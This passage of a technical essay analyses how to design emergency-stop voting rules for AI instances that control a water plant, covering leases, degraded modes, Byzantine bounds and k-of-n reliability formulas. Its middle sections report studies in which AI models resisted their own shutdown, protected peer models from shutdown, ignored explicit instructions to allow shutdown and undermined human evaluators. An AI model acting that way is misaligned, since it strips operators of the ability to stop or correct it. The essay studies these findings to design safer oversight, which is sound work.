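This advantage is easily lost. Suppose stopping takes three votes, members can withdraw their votes, and two controllers each operate a valve. Members A, B and C vote to stop, but A then withdraws its vote. A controller that counts all three votes before receiving the withdrawal closes its valve, while one that receives the withdrawal first leaves its valve open. A rule that requires "a majority of the instances now running" has a similar weakness. Two votes are a majority of three running instances but not of four, so a controller has to know which instances are running before it can act. Requiring votes from "three of these five named instances" avoids that problem.

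Leases are not monotonic either. A controller closes the valve because approvals have not arrived, and a late approval could contradict that decision. Gray and Cheriton's method replaces coordination with an assumption about clocks. Once the term has passed, the approval is void, whatever arrives later. But with two controllers, a renewal may reach only one of them, causing a partial stop. Each controller should at least keep its valve closed once a permission has lapsed, so that a late approval does not reopen it.

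The theorem also promises less than a working shutdown needs:

- **Delivery.** Hellerstein classes consistency as a safety property in the computing sense. It guarantees that a common state exists, but not that the system reaches it, so lost votes can still keep the valve open.
- **Honesty.** The theorem deals with late and reordered messages between machines that follow their program. It does not stop E from inventing a vote in A's name.
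- **Scope.** Hellerstein points out that the original proof covered only a restricted class of database queries, although people cite it as a general rule. His 2026 paper proves a broader version.
- **Design.** Hellerstein and Alvaro concede that the theorem doesn't show how to find a monotonic version of a given program. For a stop this is easy, but clearing the emergency afterwards is not monotonic, and restarting does need coordination.

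### Systems with no safe stopped state

Everything so far assumes that stopping is safe. An aircraft in flight cannot safely switch off its controls, and a ventilator cannot safely stop while a patient depends on it. A water plant cannot safely stop adding disinfectant if it cannot hold back untreated water. For such systems, a rule that treats silence as a reason to shut down could cause the accident it was supposed to prevent.

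Cutting the power should not be a universal default, because some actions that make a hazard safe need power. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* advises engineers to work out first what action makes the hazard safe, such as stopping a flow, draining a vessel or injecting a chemical that slows a reaction, and then how to carry it out. Foord and Howard's *Energise to trip?* found very little specific guidance on this choice, most of it a paragraph or two about "fail safe".

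The objection is weaker against run permission, because the permission can be limited to the AI instances' control over the machine. When it lapses, the instances lose control, but the pump, engine or ventilator keeps working. The designer then has to decide what happens next.

One option is a *degraded mode*, which keeps the essential function and gives up the rest. A water plant that must keep disinfecting could switch to a fixed dose per litre, with a hard upper limit. A ventilator could return to a preset breathing rate. The members still vote by the same rule, but "stop" now means "leave normal operation". The fixed setting has to be tolerable in every situation where the switch might happen, which is harder to show for an aircraft than for a dosing pump.

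Another option is a *staged stop*, which moves the system through a series of safer states. An aircraft, for example, can divert and land before shutting down. PTQ reports a refinery case in which losing the steam supply could have set off a cascade of shutdowns. Engineers simulated a trip with a time delay and two set points, and found that it gave the control system time to deal with less severe failures without weakening the protection. Each stage needs a deadline that the members cannot extend on their own. Otherwise, a corrupted instance could keep the system in the first stage by repeatedly reporting that it needs more time.

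The most robust option is often *handover to a simple backup*. At the water plant, a basic controller could set the dose from the flow rate alone. A powered switch would connect the AI instances to the valve. If their permission lapsed or the switch lost power, a spring would move the switch to the backup, removing the instances from control without stopping the dosing. This works only if the backup has its own power and is ready to take over, so the plant has to check it continually and raise an alarm if it fails. Requiring a fresh health report before the handover would be risky, because a missing or false report could block it.

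If none of these options is available, the designer may have to accept a rule that keeps the system running when members are silent. Stopping the system then depends on power, wiring and messages working during an emergency, so the plant needs to monitor all three and treat a silent member as an urgent fault. If a human operator could not take over in time, an AI system that nobody can safely remove from control should probably not be given control.

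## Choosing who votes, and whether AI instances should

In the example so far, the five dosing instances vote on whether to stop their own work. A designer could instead give the votes to separate monitors, simple sensors, human operators or a mixture of these. A 3-of-5 rule still works if two members withhold their votes, but it fails if three or more share a reason to withhold theirs, so the choice of voters matters as well as their number.

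### The candidates

The case for letting the AI instances vote is that they have the most information about the process, including continuous readings from every sensor and the dose they have just ordered. They may also notice when several readings look normal separately but don't fit together.

The objection to letting the AI instances vote is that they would be judging their own conduct. If they ordered an overdose because they misread the state of the water, they are likely to misread the emergency too. A stop also takes control away from them, and an instance pursuing a goal may treat that as an obstacle.

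Game theory gives one condition under which an agent has reason to accept a stop. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a robot that can act, switch itself off or leave the decision to a human. The robot has a reason to leave it to the human as long as it allows for errors in its own estimate of what the human wants. Suppose an instance believes that carrying on has an 80% chance of being worth 10 points to the plant and a 20% chance of costing it 30, while closing the valve is worth 0. On average, carrying on is worth

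0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

If an operator who knows the right answer decides, the system stops in the bad case, and the average rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Operators also make mistakes. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), whether the agent should defer depends on how confident it is in its own judgement and in the human's. If the operator chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 8 − 14e, which is better than carrying on only if e is below 3/7 (about 43%). An instance that is certain it should carry on gains nothing by deferring to anyone.

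In these models, an agent that is confident it knows more than the operators has a reason to overrule them, which weakens the argument that the instances should vote because they know the most. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues in which private information leads agents to resist shutdown even when they share the human's goals. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026), agents that would each accept shutdown alone can become unwilling as a group once they respond to one another strategically. Testing the five instances one at a time would therefore not show how they behave together. These results concern idealised agents with explicit goals, and language models may behave differently.

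A separate AI monitor watches the instances but does not set the dose, so it does not judge its own work. It can read logs and spot patterns that no single sensor would reveal. However, it may make the same errors as the instances if it runs on the same model, and the logs it reads expose it to prompt injection.

A concentration sensor with a fixed limit is much simpler. It votes to stop when the reading passes the limit. It reads no text, so prompt injection cannot affect it, and engineers can test it with a sample over the limit. But it detects only the dangers that its designers foresaw. If a delivery driver fills the tank with the wrong chemical, a sensor for the right one may read low and never reach its upper limit. The sensor also needs to be separate from the ones the instances read, or one frozen reading could corrupt both its vote and theirs.

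Human operators know what the plant is for. The 2017 analysis assumes that the human knows the goal, while the agent may be faster at processing data. The operators' main weakness is that they are slow. In the lease example, with its 60-second limit and 5-second valve, an operator has 55 seconds to notice the problem, understand it and press the button.

Human voters can also be inattentive. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to interrupt AI agents, describes exercises in which models undermined the humans who were supposed to catch them. It attributes the models' success as much to inattentive and trusting evaluators as to the models' skill. An operator who sees only status reports written by the instances would add little protection, so the control room needs its own flow meter and concentration display.

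### How well AI agents reach agreement

In some designs, the instances discuss the situation and decide together. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested how well language-model agents do this in a simple game. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had to agree on one of the starting numbers. In each round, every agent sent the others a number and a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number.

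Groups of four, eight or 16 agents played 600 games without any malicious agents. Only 41.6% ended in valid agreement, meaning all the agents held the same number and one of them had started with it. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of 16. The choice of model made a larger difference than group size. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its games, and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%.

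Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones, using the larger model. Even one malicious agent sharply reduced the success rate. Most failures were timeouts (a loss of liveness), and the groups rarely ended a game with a wrong or inconsistent result (a loss of safety). A deadlock like this would keep the valve open under a stop-vote rule and close it under run permission.

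These figures don't show how often a 3-of-5 stop would fail. The agents in the game had to agree on one of many numbers, whereas each instance at the water plant can send its own stop vote to the valve controller without persuading the others. Both models were small, and the gap between them suggests that a stronger model might do better. On the other hand, the malicious agents had to send everyone the same message, so they couldn't lie to some agents and not others, as instance E did earlier.

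Qwen3-14B's success rate also fell from 75.4% to 59.1% when the prompt warned that malicious agents might be present, although none were. Telling the instances to suspect one another could therefore delay a decision. It seems safer to protect against a corrupted member through the rule the valve controller uses to count votes.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Classical theory guarantees that N agents can agree despite B Byzantine ones if N ≥ 3B + 1, so five agents can tolerate one. The language-model agents in the study sometimes failed to agree even when they were well within that limit. The researchers then wrapped the agents in classical filters, fixed algorithms that discard extreme values before an agent updates its own value. This restored agreement where all agents could communicate with one another, and improved it in suitable networks with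 fewer connections.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. They found that language-model agents were more sceptical of false messages than traditional agents, which made them more reliable across several network layouts. Their voting method measures each agent's confidence and gives more weight to messages from more confident agents. It performed well even when six in seven agents (85.7%) were faulty.

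The two sets of results may differ because the tasks differ. Zheng and colleagues used mathematical reasoning and safety assessments, where a healthy agent can check a claim and reject a wrong one. The number game had no correct answer, so scepticism could not help an agent choose. An emergency is somewhere between the two, because an instance can check the concentration but may have to judge an unusual pattern.

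Both features carry risks in a shutdown. An instance that guards against false alarms may also discount a true one, so each instance should vote on its own readings without waiting for the others to convince it. Confidence weighting could give a corrupted instance extra influence if it reports higher confidence than the healthy ones. Weighting also makes the stop rule harder to analyse, because the number of members that can refuse without preventing a stop changes from vote to vote.

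### AI agents asked to stop other agents

All of this assumes that an instance which detects the danger will vote to stop. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether AI models carry out tasks that lead to another model's shutdown.

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave models a routine task and information about past dealings with another model, the "peer". Doing the task as instructed would contribute to the peer's shutdown, and nobody told the models to protect it. All seven models in the first version of the study, and all eight in the later conference version, sometimes disobeyed their instructions in order to keep the peer running. They did this even for peers that had been uncooperative, though more often for cooperative ones, and the rate reached 99% in some conditions.

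Some models were also more likely to resist their own shutdown when a peer was present. Berkeley RDI's newsletter *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro resisted 31% of the time when a peer existed, but rarely when alone. In a separate experiment with four models, Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found that mentioning a peer raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. Some of the four models overrode the instruction, some openly refused it on ethical grounds, and some complied fully.

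*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication of the Berkeley study, tested five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. The results for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got results different from their published ones when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up. The replication team suspects that the vendor changed something but could not confirm it. A plant that rents its models could likewise end up with a voter that behaves differently from the one its engineers tested.

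The replication also makes it harder to choose a model to use as a monitor. Among the Qwen3.5 models, the smaller ones generally protected their peers more, so a small model is not automatically a safer choice. More reasoning effort made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but made GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less protective.

The University of Stuttgart and the University of Oxford ran a larger test, led by Thilo Hagendorff, which the German trade press covered in September 2026. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), agents based on 17 models interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The headline of Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) says that the agents sabotaged their own shutdown, but etailment describes interference with a partner's shutdown.

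The researchers gave the agents no work to finish before the shutdown and only asked them to explore their environment. They then varied the conditions. The last column of this table applies the results to the water plant, which is an inference because the study did not involve industrial equipment.

| Condition | Interference | Possible lesson for the plant |
|---|---|---|
| More agents took part | Rose | Adding instances does not necessarily make a stop more likely |
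| The shutdown seemed more final | Rose | Instances may accept closing a valve more readily than deleting a colleague |
| The instructions banned interference | Fell, but not to zero | A rule in the prompt is not enough |
| The target was an unfamiliar agent | Fell | A monitor should have no shared history with the instances |
| The agents had an unrelated task | Almost disappeared | Little help, because a voter's task is to decide on the stop |
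| The agents' own task triggered the shutdown | Rose again | A voter is in this position |
| Shutdown was a routine event | Fell considerably | Regular tests may make a real stop more reliable |

None of these experiments used a k-of-n vote, so their percentages do not estimate how often an instance would withhold a stop vote. They may understate the problem, because the agents generally had to act to prevent the shutdown, while an unwilling instance under a stop-vote rule only has to do nothing.

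### The dispute over what the results mean

People were already arguing about similar findings from 2025. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models simple maths problems and told them partway through that the computer would shut down. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs.

One reply is that ambiguous instructions explain much of this. The models had problems to solve, a shutdown would prevent them from finishing, and they weren't told whether solving the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. A model that kept working may have misjudged its priorities without having any preference for staying on.

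Palisade tested this by telling the models to allow the shutdown even if their work was incomplete, and to put this instruction above all others. News Ghana reports that the rate of interference by xAI's Grok 4 then fell from 92.6% to 72%, so the ambiguity mattered but explained less than a quarter of the interference. The rate rose to 97% when Palisade moved the instruction to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to have higher authority. *The Law of Stop* reports that most of the models also interfered more after this change. The increase is hard to explain if the models only needed a clear order from the right authority.

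The Stuttgart and Oxford design removes part of the ambiguity, because the agents had no unfinished work to protect. An agent asked only to explore may still not know whether it is allowed to change things. But some interference continued even after an explicit ban, so unclear permission can't be the whole explanation.

Another suggestion is that the models imitate people. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai points out in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) that models learn from human data and that people are protective by default. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute is more sceptical of any social interpretation. He thinks it is more robust to say that "models are just doing weird things" and try to understand them better. Fortune (2026) reports that the Berkeley researchers consider both learned human patterns and a general aversion to harming other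 agents as possible explanations.

In the replication's tests on four models, the researchers replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The models protected the human about as much as the AI, which gives some support to the broader explanations and counts against a special loyalty among AI systems. This protectiveness would still be a problem in a shutdown vote, because a member that is reluctant to harm anyone may also be reluctant to switch off a colleague.

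Berkeley RDI uses "peer-preservation" only as a label for the behaviour and does not claim that the models are conscious or have genuine intent. According to a Bulgarian news report, *ИИ иска право на самозащита*, the Stuttgart and Oxford researchers also reject the conclusion that the systems are conscious, and they call for safeguards that the systems cannot bypass. *The Law of Stop* says that studies of this kind use stylised dilemmas, that the models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody knows how common the behaviour is in real use.

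### Letting AI instances cause a stop but not prevent one

A designer can decide who votes without settling this dispute. If models have something like a preference against shutdown, a rule that needs their votes gives an interested party a veto. If instructions confuse them or they imitate human behaviour, their votes depend on wording, context and model version. In both cases, the valve may stay open when it should close.

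Clearer prompts and routine tests should help a confused model, but may not help an unwilling one. Both are worth trying, but an emergency stop should not depend on either.

Neither reading justifies ignoring an instance that votes to stop. It may have noticed the wrong chemical in the tank, and if it is mistaken, the usual result is a needless stop. AI votes should therefore be an additional way to stop the plant, but they should not be able to block the other ways.

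Adding more voters does not achieve this alone. Suppose the plant has five instances, three separate concentration sensors and an operator with a stop button. One option is to pool all nine and require five votes. Another is to give each group its own route to the valve controller, so that two of the three sensors, three of the five instances, or the operator alone can close the valve.

| Votes to stop | Single pool, 5-of-9 | Separate routes |
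|---|---|---|
| All three sensors and the operator, but no instance | Stays open | **Closes** |
| Two sensors only | Stays open | **Closes** |
| Three instances that have detected the wrong chemical | Stays open | **Closes** |
| Three instances that are mistaken | Stays open | **Closes needlessly** |

In the single pool, the five instances can block a stop that every sensor and the operator support, which they cannot do with separate routes. Suppose the sensors miss one emergency in 100 and the instances miss one in three. If these misses are independent, both groups miss only one emergency in 300. If the instances never vote to stop, the figure returns to one in 100, the same as with the sensors alone. As long as the instances' route does not interfere with the others, adding it cannot make the system more likely to fail to stop when it should, but it can cause more needless stops.

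The same principle applies to run permission. The valve should stay open only while at least three instances and at least two sensors approve and the operator has not pressed the button, so the instances can never permit dosing on their own.

It also helps to separate closing the valve from shutting down an instance. The experiments were about shutting down AI models, so their results apply most directly to votes to switch off a member such as E. Closing the valve can leave all five instances running, so the instances may be more willing to vote for it. They can also report evidence against E, but the decision to switch E off should rest with the operators and simple equipment.

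Some groups of AI agents, such as those that write software, do nothing a concentration sensor could measure. In such a group, an AI monitor may be the only member that can detect certain dangers in time. The evidence favours giving that job to a model from a different family, with no record of working with the agents it watches, and retesting it after every update. The operators would still need a way to stop the group without the monitor's consent.

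## Setting the number of votes that triggers a stop

After choosing the voters, a designer must choose k, the number of votes needed to close the valve. This choice sets the balance between failures on demand and needless stops. Engineers have formulas for both risks when devices break by accident. Corrupted members require a different calculation because they can wait for an emergency to misbehave.

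### Accidental faults between tests

How often a hidden fault defeats a stop depends on λ (lambda), the rate at which a device develops such faults, and T, the time between the periodic *proof tests* that find them.

Just after a test, the device works. After a time t, the probability that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. An emergency can come at any moment between two tests, so the useful figure is the average of λt over the whole interval:

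(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2.

Engineers call this the average probability of failure on demand. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand also interpret it as the fraction of time the device could not respond.

The other common rules follow in the same way:

- **1-of-2** fails only if both devices have failed, which has probability (λt)². The average is (λT)²/3.
- **2-of-2** fails if either device has failed, which has probability of about 2λt. The average is λT.
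- **2-of-3** fails if any two devices have failed. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is about 3(λt)² and the average is (λT)².

Squaring the single-device average gives (λT)²/4, which is too low for the 1-of-2 rule. Each device is most likely to be broken late in the interval, so the two tend to be broken at the same time even though their faults are independent.

In general, n − k + 1 failed members are enough to block a k-of-n stop. Lundteigen and Rausand's formula multiplies the number of ways to choose that many members by

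(λT)^(n−k+1) / (n − k + 2).

For a 3-of-5 rule, there are ten ways to choose three members, so the result is 2.5(λT)³. For a 3-of-3 rule, the formula gives 3λT/2. A table in the same slides lists 2λT/2 instead, apparently a misprint.

The formulas assume that the members are identical, fail independently, are tested at the same time and are as good as new after each test. They also leave out repair time.

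### Accidental needless stops

False trips follow a different pattern because they are usually noticed when they happen. Let λₛ be the rate at which one device fails in a way that makes it vote to stop, and let R be the repair time. A single device falsely trips the plant at rate λₛ, and a 1-of-2 pair does so at 2λₛ because either device can trip it alone.

Under a 2-of-2 rule, one false vote causes a needless stop only if the second device also fails before the first is repaired. The first failure occurs at a rate of 2λₛ, and the second device fails within the repair time with probability λₛR, so the rate of needless stops is 2λₛ²R. With three devices, the first failure occurs at a rate of 3λₛ and either of the other two can cast the second false vote, so the rate of needless stops is 6λₛ²R. Ye derives the same results from a general formula for any k and n.

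Kenexis publishes example figures for all four rules. The formulas match its figures for failure on demand if λT is 0.0657, which would result, for example, from 7.5 dangerous faults per million hours and a yearly test. They also match its rates of needless stops if those rates are per hour and a repair takes 72 hours.

| Stop rule | Formula for failure on demand | Kenexis's figure | Needless stops per hour | Average time between needless stops |
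|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | λT/2 | 0.033 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 25 years |
| 1-of-2 | (λT)²/3 | 0.0014 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 years |
| 2-of-2 | λT | 0.066 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 39,000 years |
| 2-of-3 | (λT)² | 0.0043 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 13,000 years |

A probability of failure on demand of 0.033 means that the single device is out of action for about 12 days a year without anyone knowing. The 2-of-3 rule cuts this to about 38 hours and makes needless stops roughly 500 times rarer than with the single device. A 1-of-2 pair cuts it further, to about 12 hours, but causes twice as many needless stops as the single device.

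The figure of 13,000 years without a needless stop assumes that the devices fail independently. Needless stops are likely to be more frequent in a real plant, because a single cause can trip two devices at once, and such trips would account for most of the needless stops.

The formulas also need checking. Ye found that a technical report from ISA, an engineering society, uses the wrong formula for needless stops under a 2-of-4 rule. Omeiri, Hamaidi and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of the IEC 61508 PFH formula for 2oo3 configuration*, tested the standard's formula for the hourly rate of dangerous failures, a different measure from the one in the table. Their derivation contained terms that the standard's formula lacks, and they concluded that the standard underestimates this rate.

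### Limits on k when members are corrupted

λ describes how often a device breaks by chance. A corrupted member may work perfectly in every test and refuse its vote only in the emergency, so its past failure rate says little about what it will do. The usual approach is to assume that up to f members are corrupted and do whatever harms the system most.

In an emergency, the worst they can do is withhold their votes. The other n − f members must then be able to stop the system without them, so

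k ≤ n − f.

When nothing is wrong, the worst they can do is all vote to stop. To prevent them from stopping the system on their own, the rule must require at least one vote more than they have:

k ≥ f + 1.

Both conditions can hold only if f + 1 ≤ n − f, which means n ≥ 2f + 1. A system needs at least three members to withstand one corrupted member, and at least five to withstand two. If one of the five instances at the water plant is corrupted, k can be 2, 3 or 4. If two are corrupted, only k = 3 satisfies both conditions.

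The first condition protects people, while the second mainly protects production. A designer may drop the second condition if a needless stop causes little loss and the operators can quickly remove the member that caused it. A 1-of-n rule then needs only f + 1 members, because a single honest member can stop the plant.

Both conditions also depend on every honest member judging the situation correctly. If the rule should still work when h honest members miss the danger, k can be at most n − f − h. If it should also withstand false alarms from h honest members, k must be at least f + h + 1. With five members, one of them corrupted, and one honest mistake in either direction, k has to be 3.

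### Why general agreement needs more members

Most references probably give 3f + 1 as the number of members a system needs to withstand f Byzantine faults. deVadoss and Artzt use that figure for their AI modules, so they call for four modules to withstand one fault. The figure comes from a harder problem than stopping, in which all the members must agree on one of several choices.

Lamport and colleagues prove the bound for *oral* messages, which a member can alter when it passes them on. In the earlier example with three generals, a loyal lieutenant could not tell whether his colleague or the commander was lying. Since loyal lieutenants have to obey a loyal commander, each must follow whatever order he receives, regardless of what his colleague reports. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

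The same bound applies to larger groups. If six members could withstand two traitors, three generals could each play the part of two members. One treacherous general would then control only two of the six, so the three generals could withstand one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues show that the bound also applies to approximate agreement, such as when the loyal generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

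Digital signatures change this because a lieutenant can pass on the commander's signed order, but nobody can alter it. Lamport and colleagues find that with one commander, signatures make agreement possible with any number of traitors. But if every member starts with its own proposal, honest members must be in the majority.

Signatures help less when messages can be arbitrarily late. Suppose instances A, B and E are choosing a dose, and E is corrupted. Any two must be able to decide, because the third may have crashed. While the connection between A and B is slow, E signs a dose of 3 with A and a dose of 5 with B. Each dose now has the two valid signatures it needs, so A and B each act before they can prove that E signed both.

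With four members and a quorum of three, any two quorums share at least two members. At most one of those is corrupted, so at least one honest member belongs to both quorums and will not sign two different doses. This overlap is the reason for requiring 3f + 1 members. *On the impossibility of Byzantine agreement for n=3f in partial synchrony* (2019), a post on the blog Decentralized Thoughts, presents Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's theorem that 3f members are too few when network delays have no limit the members can rely on, even if the members have trusted signing keys.

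A one-way stop avoids this conflict because only stopping needs proof and no later vote can cancel a stop. If E signs both "stop" and "carry on", the controller counts only the stop vote, so E cannot create two conflicting decisions.

Signatures also prevent the earlier partial stop, in which E told only A and B that it voted to stop. With signed votes, A can forward all three stop votes to C and D, which then stop too. A set of k signed stop votes is called a *stop certificate*. It stops any member that receives it, however late it arrives, although a late stop may not help the plant.

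| Task | Members needed | One corrupted | Two corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way stop with signed votes | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Agreement on one of several values, signed, known limit on delays | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| The same, signed, no known limit on delays | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The same, unsigned | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |

A single valve controller with a separate wire from each instance does not need signed votes, because the wire identifies the sender. Signatures are needed if votes travel over a shared network or through other members, or if several controllers have to stop together.

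Designers who use one protocol for both the dose and the stop need to meet the stricter requirement. *Synchronous Consensus with Optimal Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees* (2019) shows that, with signing keys, a protocol for n members can withstand tₛ corrupted members when messages arrive on time and tₐ when they do not, if and only if tₐ + 2tₛ < n. With five members, a protocol that withstands two corrupted members when messages arrive on time cannot withstand even one when they do not, a limit that a separate stop rule avoids.

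Adding modules can make a stop less reliable if the quorum grows too. In an example with five modules and one fault, deVadoss and Artzt suggest that at least four modules agree before an action becomes final. If a stop follows the same 4-of-5 rule, two modules can block it by refusing.

### Five instances that make mistakes

The bounds show which rules can work. To estimate how often they work, the example also needs error rates for the honest instances. The λT formulas suit a switch that jams and stays jammed until someone tests it. An AI instance can also misjudge one emergency and recognise the next, so a fixed probability of missing each emergency is a simpler model.

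Suppose, for illustration, that an honest instance has a 0.1 probability of missing a real danger and a 0.01 probability of voting to stop on a day when nothing is wrong. Suppose also that the instances err independently, though five copies of the same model probably would not.

Under a k-of-5 rule, the system fails on demand if fewer than k instances vote to stop. For k = 3, this means that zero, one or two of them detect the danger:

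0.1⁵ + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ + 10 × 0.9² × 0.1³ = 0.00856.

If E is corrupted and never votes to stop, three of the four honest instances must detect the danger to trigger a stop. The same calculation with four instances gives 0.0523, about six times as much.

| Votes needed | Failure on demand, all five honest | Failure on demand, one member never votes to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.004 |
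| 3 | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 1 |

The 5-of-5 rule would be a poor choice even without corruption. Each instance is right nine times out of ten, but all five are right only 59% of the time, so the plant would fail to stop in 41% of emergencies.

A 4-of-5 rule satisfies the bound k ≤ n − f for one corrupted member, because the four honest members can stop the plant without E. But the bound guarantees only that a stop is possible. To stop the plant without E, all four have to notice the danger, and in about a third of emergencies at least one of them does not.

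The same applies to 3-of-5 with two corrupted members. It is the only rule for five members that meets both bounds, but it needs all three honest members to detect the danger, so it fails 27% of the time. With exactly 2f + 1 members, one missed detection by an honest member is enough to prevent the stop. With seven members, two of them corrupted, a 3-of-7 rule would need only three of the five honest votes and would fail 0.9% of the time. The two corrupted members could still cause a needless stop if one honest member raised a false alarm.

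The last column also describes the plant while one instance is out for repair, if k stays the same. Taking the whole group out of service would be worse. In an example by Lundteigen and Rausand, engineers disconnect both members of a 1-of-2 pair for a month whenever they find one has failed. These disconnections add about 57 times as much to the probability of failure on demand as hidden faults do.

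False alarms show the opposite pattern. The next table gives the probability of a needless stop on a day when nothing is wrong. In the last column, one corrupted member votes to stop every day.

| Votes needed | Needless stop, all five honest | Needless stop, one member always votes to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.00098 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.0000099 | 0.00059 |
| 4 | 0.00000005 | 0.000004 |
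| 5 | 0.0000000001 | 0.00000001 |

With five honest instances, a 1-of-5 rule would stop the plant needlessly about 18 times a year, a 2-of-5 rule about once every three years, and a 3-of-5 rule less than once every 200 years. If E always votes to stop, there would be about 14 needless stops a year under the 2-of-5 rule and about one every five years under the 3-of-5 rule.

If E can see the other votes, it can wait until an honest instance raises a false alarm and then add its own vote to stop. Under a 2-of-5 rule, this causes just as many needless stops as voting to stop every day, and it is harder to spot.

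Lamport and colleagues argue that a few traitors can change a majority decision only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and that neither decision could then be called bad. This is less reassuring at a water plant. If two of the four honest instances detect a real overdose and two miss it, E's vote decides the outcome under a 3-of-5 rule, and one of the two outcomes is clearly bad.

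### Choosing k from the costs

To choose between the rules, a designer must also know how often real danger occurs and what each error costs. Suppose the water plant has a serious overdose on one day in ten years. Failing to stop the plant that day costs $10 million, and a needless stop costs $10,000.

The expected cost of missed emergencies is 0.1 × $10 million, or $1 million a year, multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. The expected cost of needless stops is about 365 × $10,000, or $3.65 million a year, multiplied by the daily probability of a needless stop. With five honest instances, the 2-of-5 rule costs

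$1 million × 0.00046 + $3.65 million × 0.00098 ≈ $4,000 a year.

| Votes needed | All five honest | One never votes to stop | One always votes to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $179,000 | $144,000 | $3.6 million |
| 2 | **$4,000** | **$5,900** | $144,000 |
| 3 | $8,600 | $52,000 | **$5,900** |
| 4 | $81,000 | $344,000 | $52,000 |
| 5 | $410,000 | $1 million | $344,000 |

On these numbers, requiring two votes is best if the instances are honest or if the corrupted one refuses to stop the plant, and requiring three is best if it keeps trying to stop the plant. But an instance that keeps causing needless stops gives the operators a reason to investigate it, while one that plans to refuse looks normal until the emergency and so can go undetected for longer. If, within a week, the operators withdraw the vote of an instance that always votes to stop, the expected cost of its false votes under a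 2-of-5 rule is about $2,800. If nobody discovers a refusing instance for a year, 3-of-5 costs about $46,000 more than 2-of-5.

This favours 2-of-5 for the example plant if it only has to withstand one corrupted member and the operators investigate needless stops promptly. If it has to withstand two, adding members is probably better, because under 2-of-5 the two corrupted members could close the valve at any time.

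There is a shorter way to compare two neighbouring values of k. Raising k from 2 to 3 makes a difference only when exactly two instances vote to stop. With five honest instances, this happens in 0.81% of emergencies, where the higher threshold causes a failure, and on 0.097% of normal days, where it prevents a needless stop. Define

β = (chance of no danger × cost of a needless stop) / (chance of danger × cost of a missed one).

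The third vote is worth requiring only if β is greater than 0.81/0.097, or about 8.3. At the water plant, β is about 3.65, so two votes are better.

Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, turns this comparison into a formula. Let m be the probability that a member misses a real danger and a the probability that it raises a false alarm, and define t = (1 − m)/a and r = m/(1 − a). The best k is

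(ln β − n ln r) / ln(t/r),

rounded up to a whole number. With m = 0.1 and a = 0.01, t is 90 and r is 0.101. The formula gives 1.88, which rounds up to 2.

A designer can use the calculation to test how much the answer depends on the estimates. Three votes would be better than two if overdoses happened less often than once in about 23 years, or if a needless stop cost more than about $23,000. Estimates of rare accidents can easily be wrong by that much, so the calculation only weakly favors two votes over three. It does rule out one and four, since a single vote would be best only if a missed overdose cost nearly $4 billion, and requiring four would make sense only if β were above 7,400.

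The miss rate is also a guess, and probably the least certain one for an AI model. If an honest instance missed 30% of emergencies instead of 10%, a 3-of-5 rule would miss 16% of emergencies and a 2-of-5 rule would miss 3%. A designer who doesn't know how well the instances detect danger therefore has a reason to prefer the lower threshold.

By Sah's formula, a simple majority is the best rule for an odd number of members if misses and false alarms are equally likely and β is 1, so that the two system errors carry equal weight. The example instances miss dangers ten times as often as they raise false alarms, so the best threshold grows more slowly than a majority would. Each additional instance raises the formula's unrounded result by about 0.34, so k should rise by one for roughly every three added.

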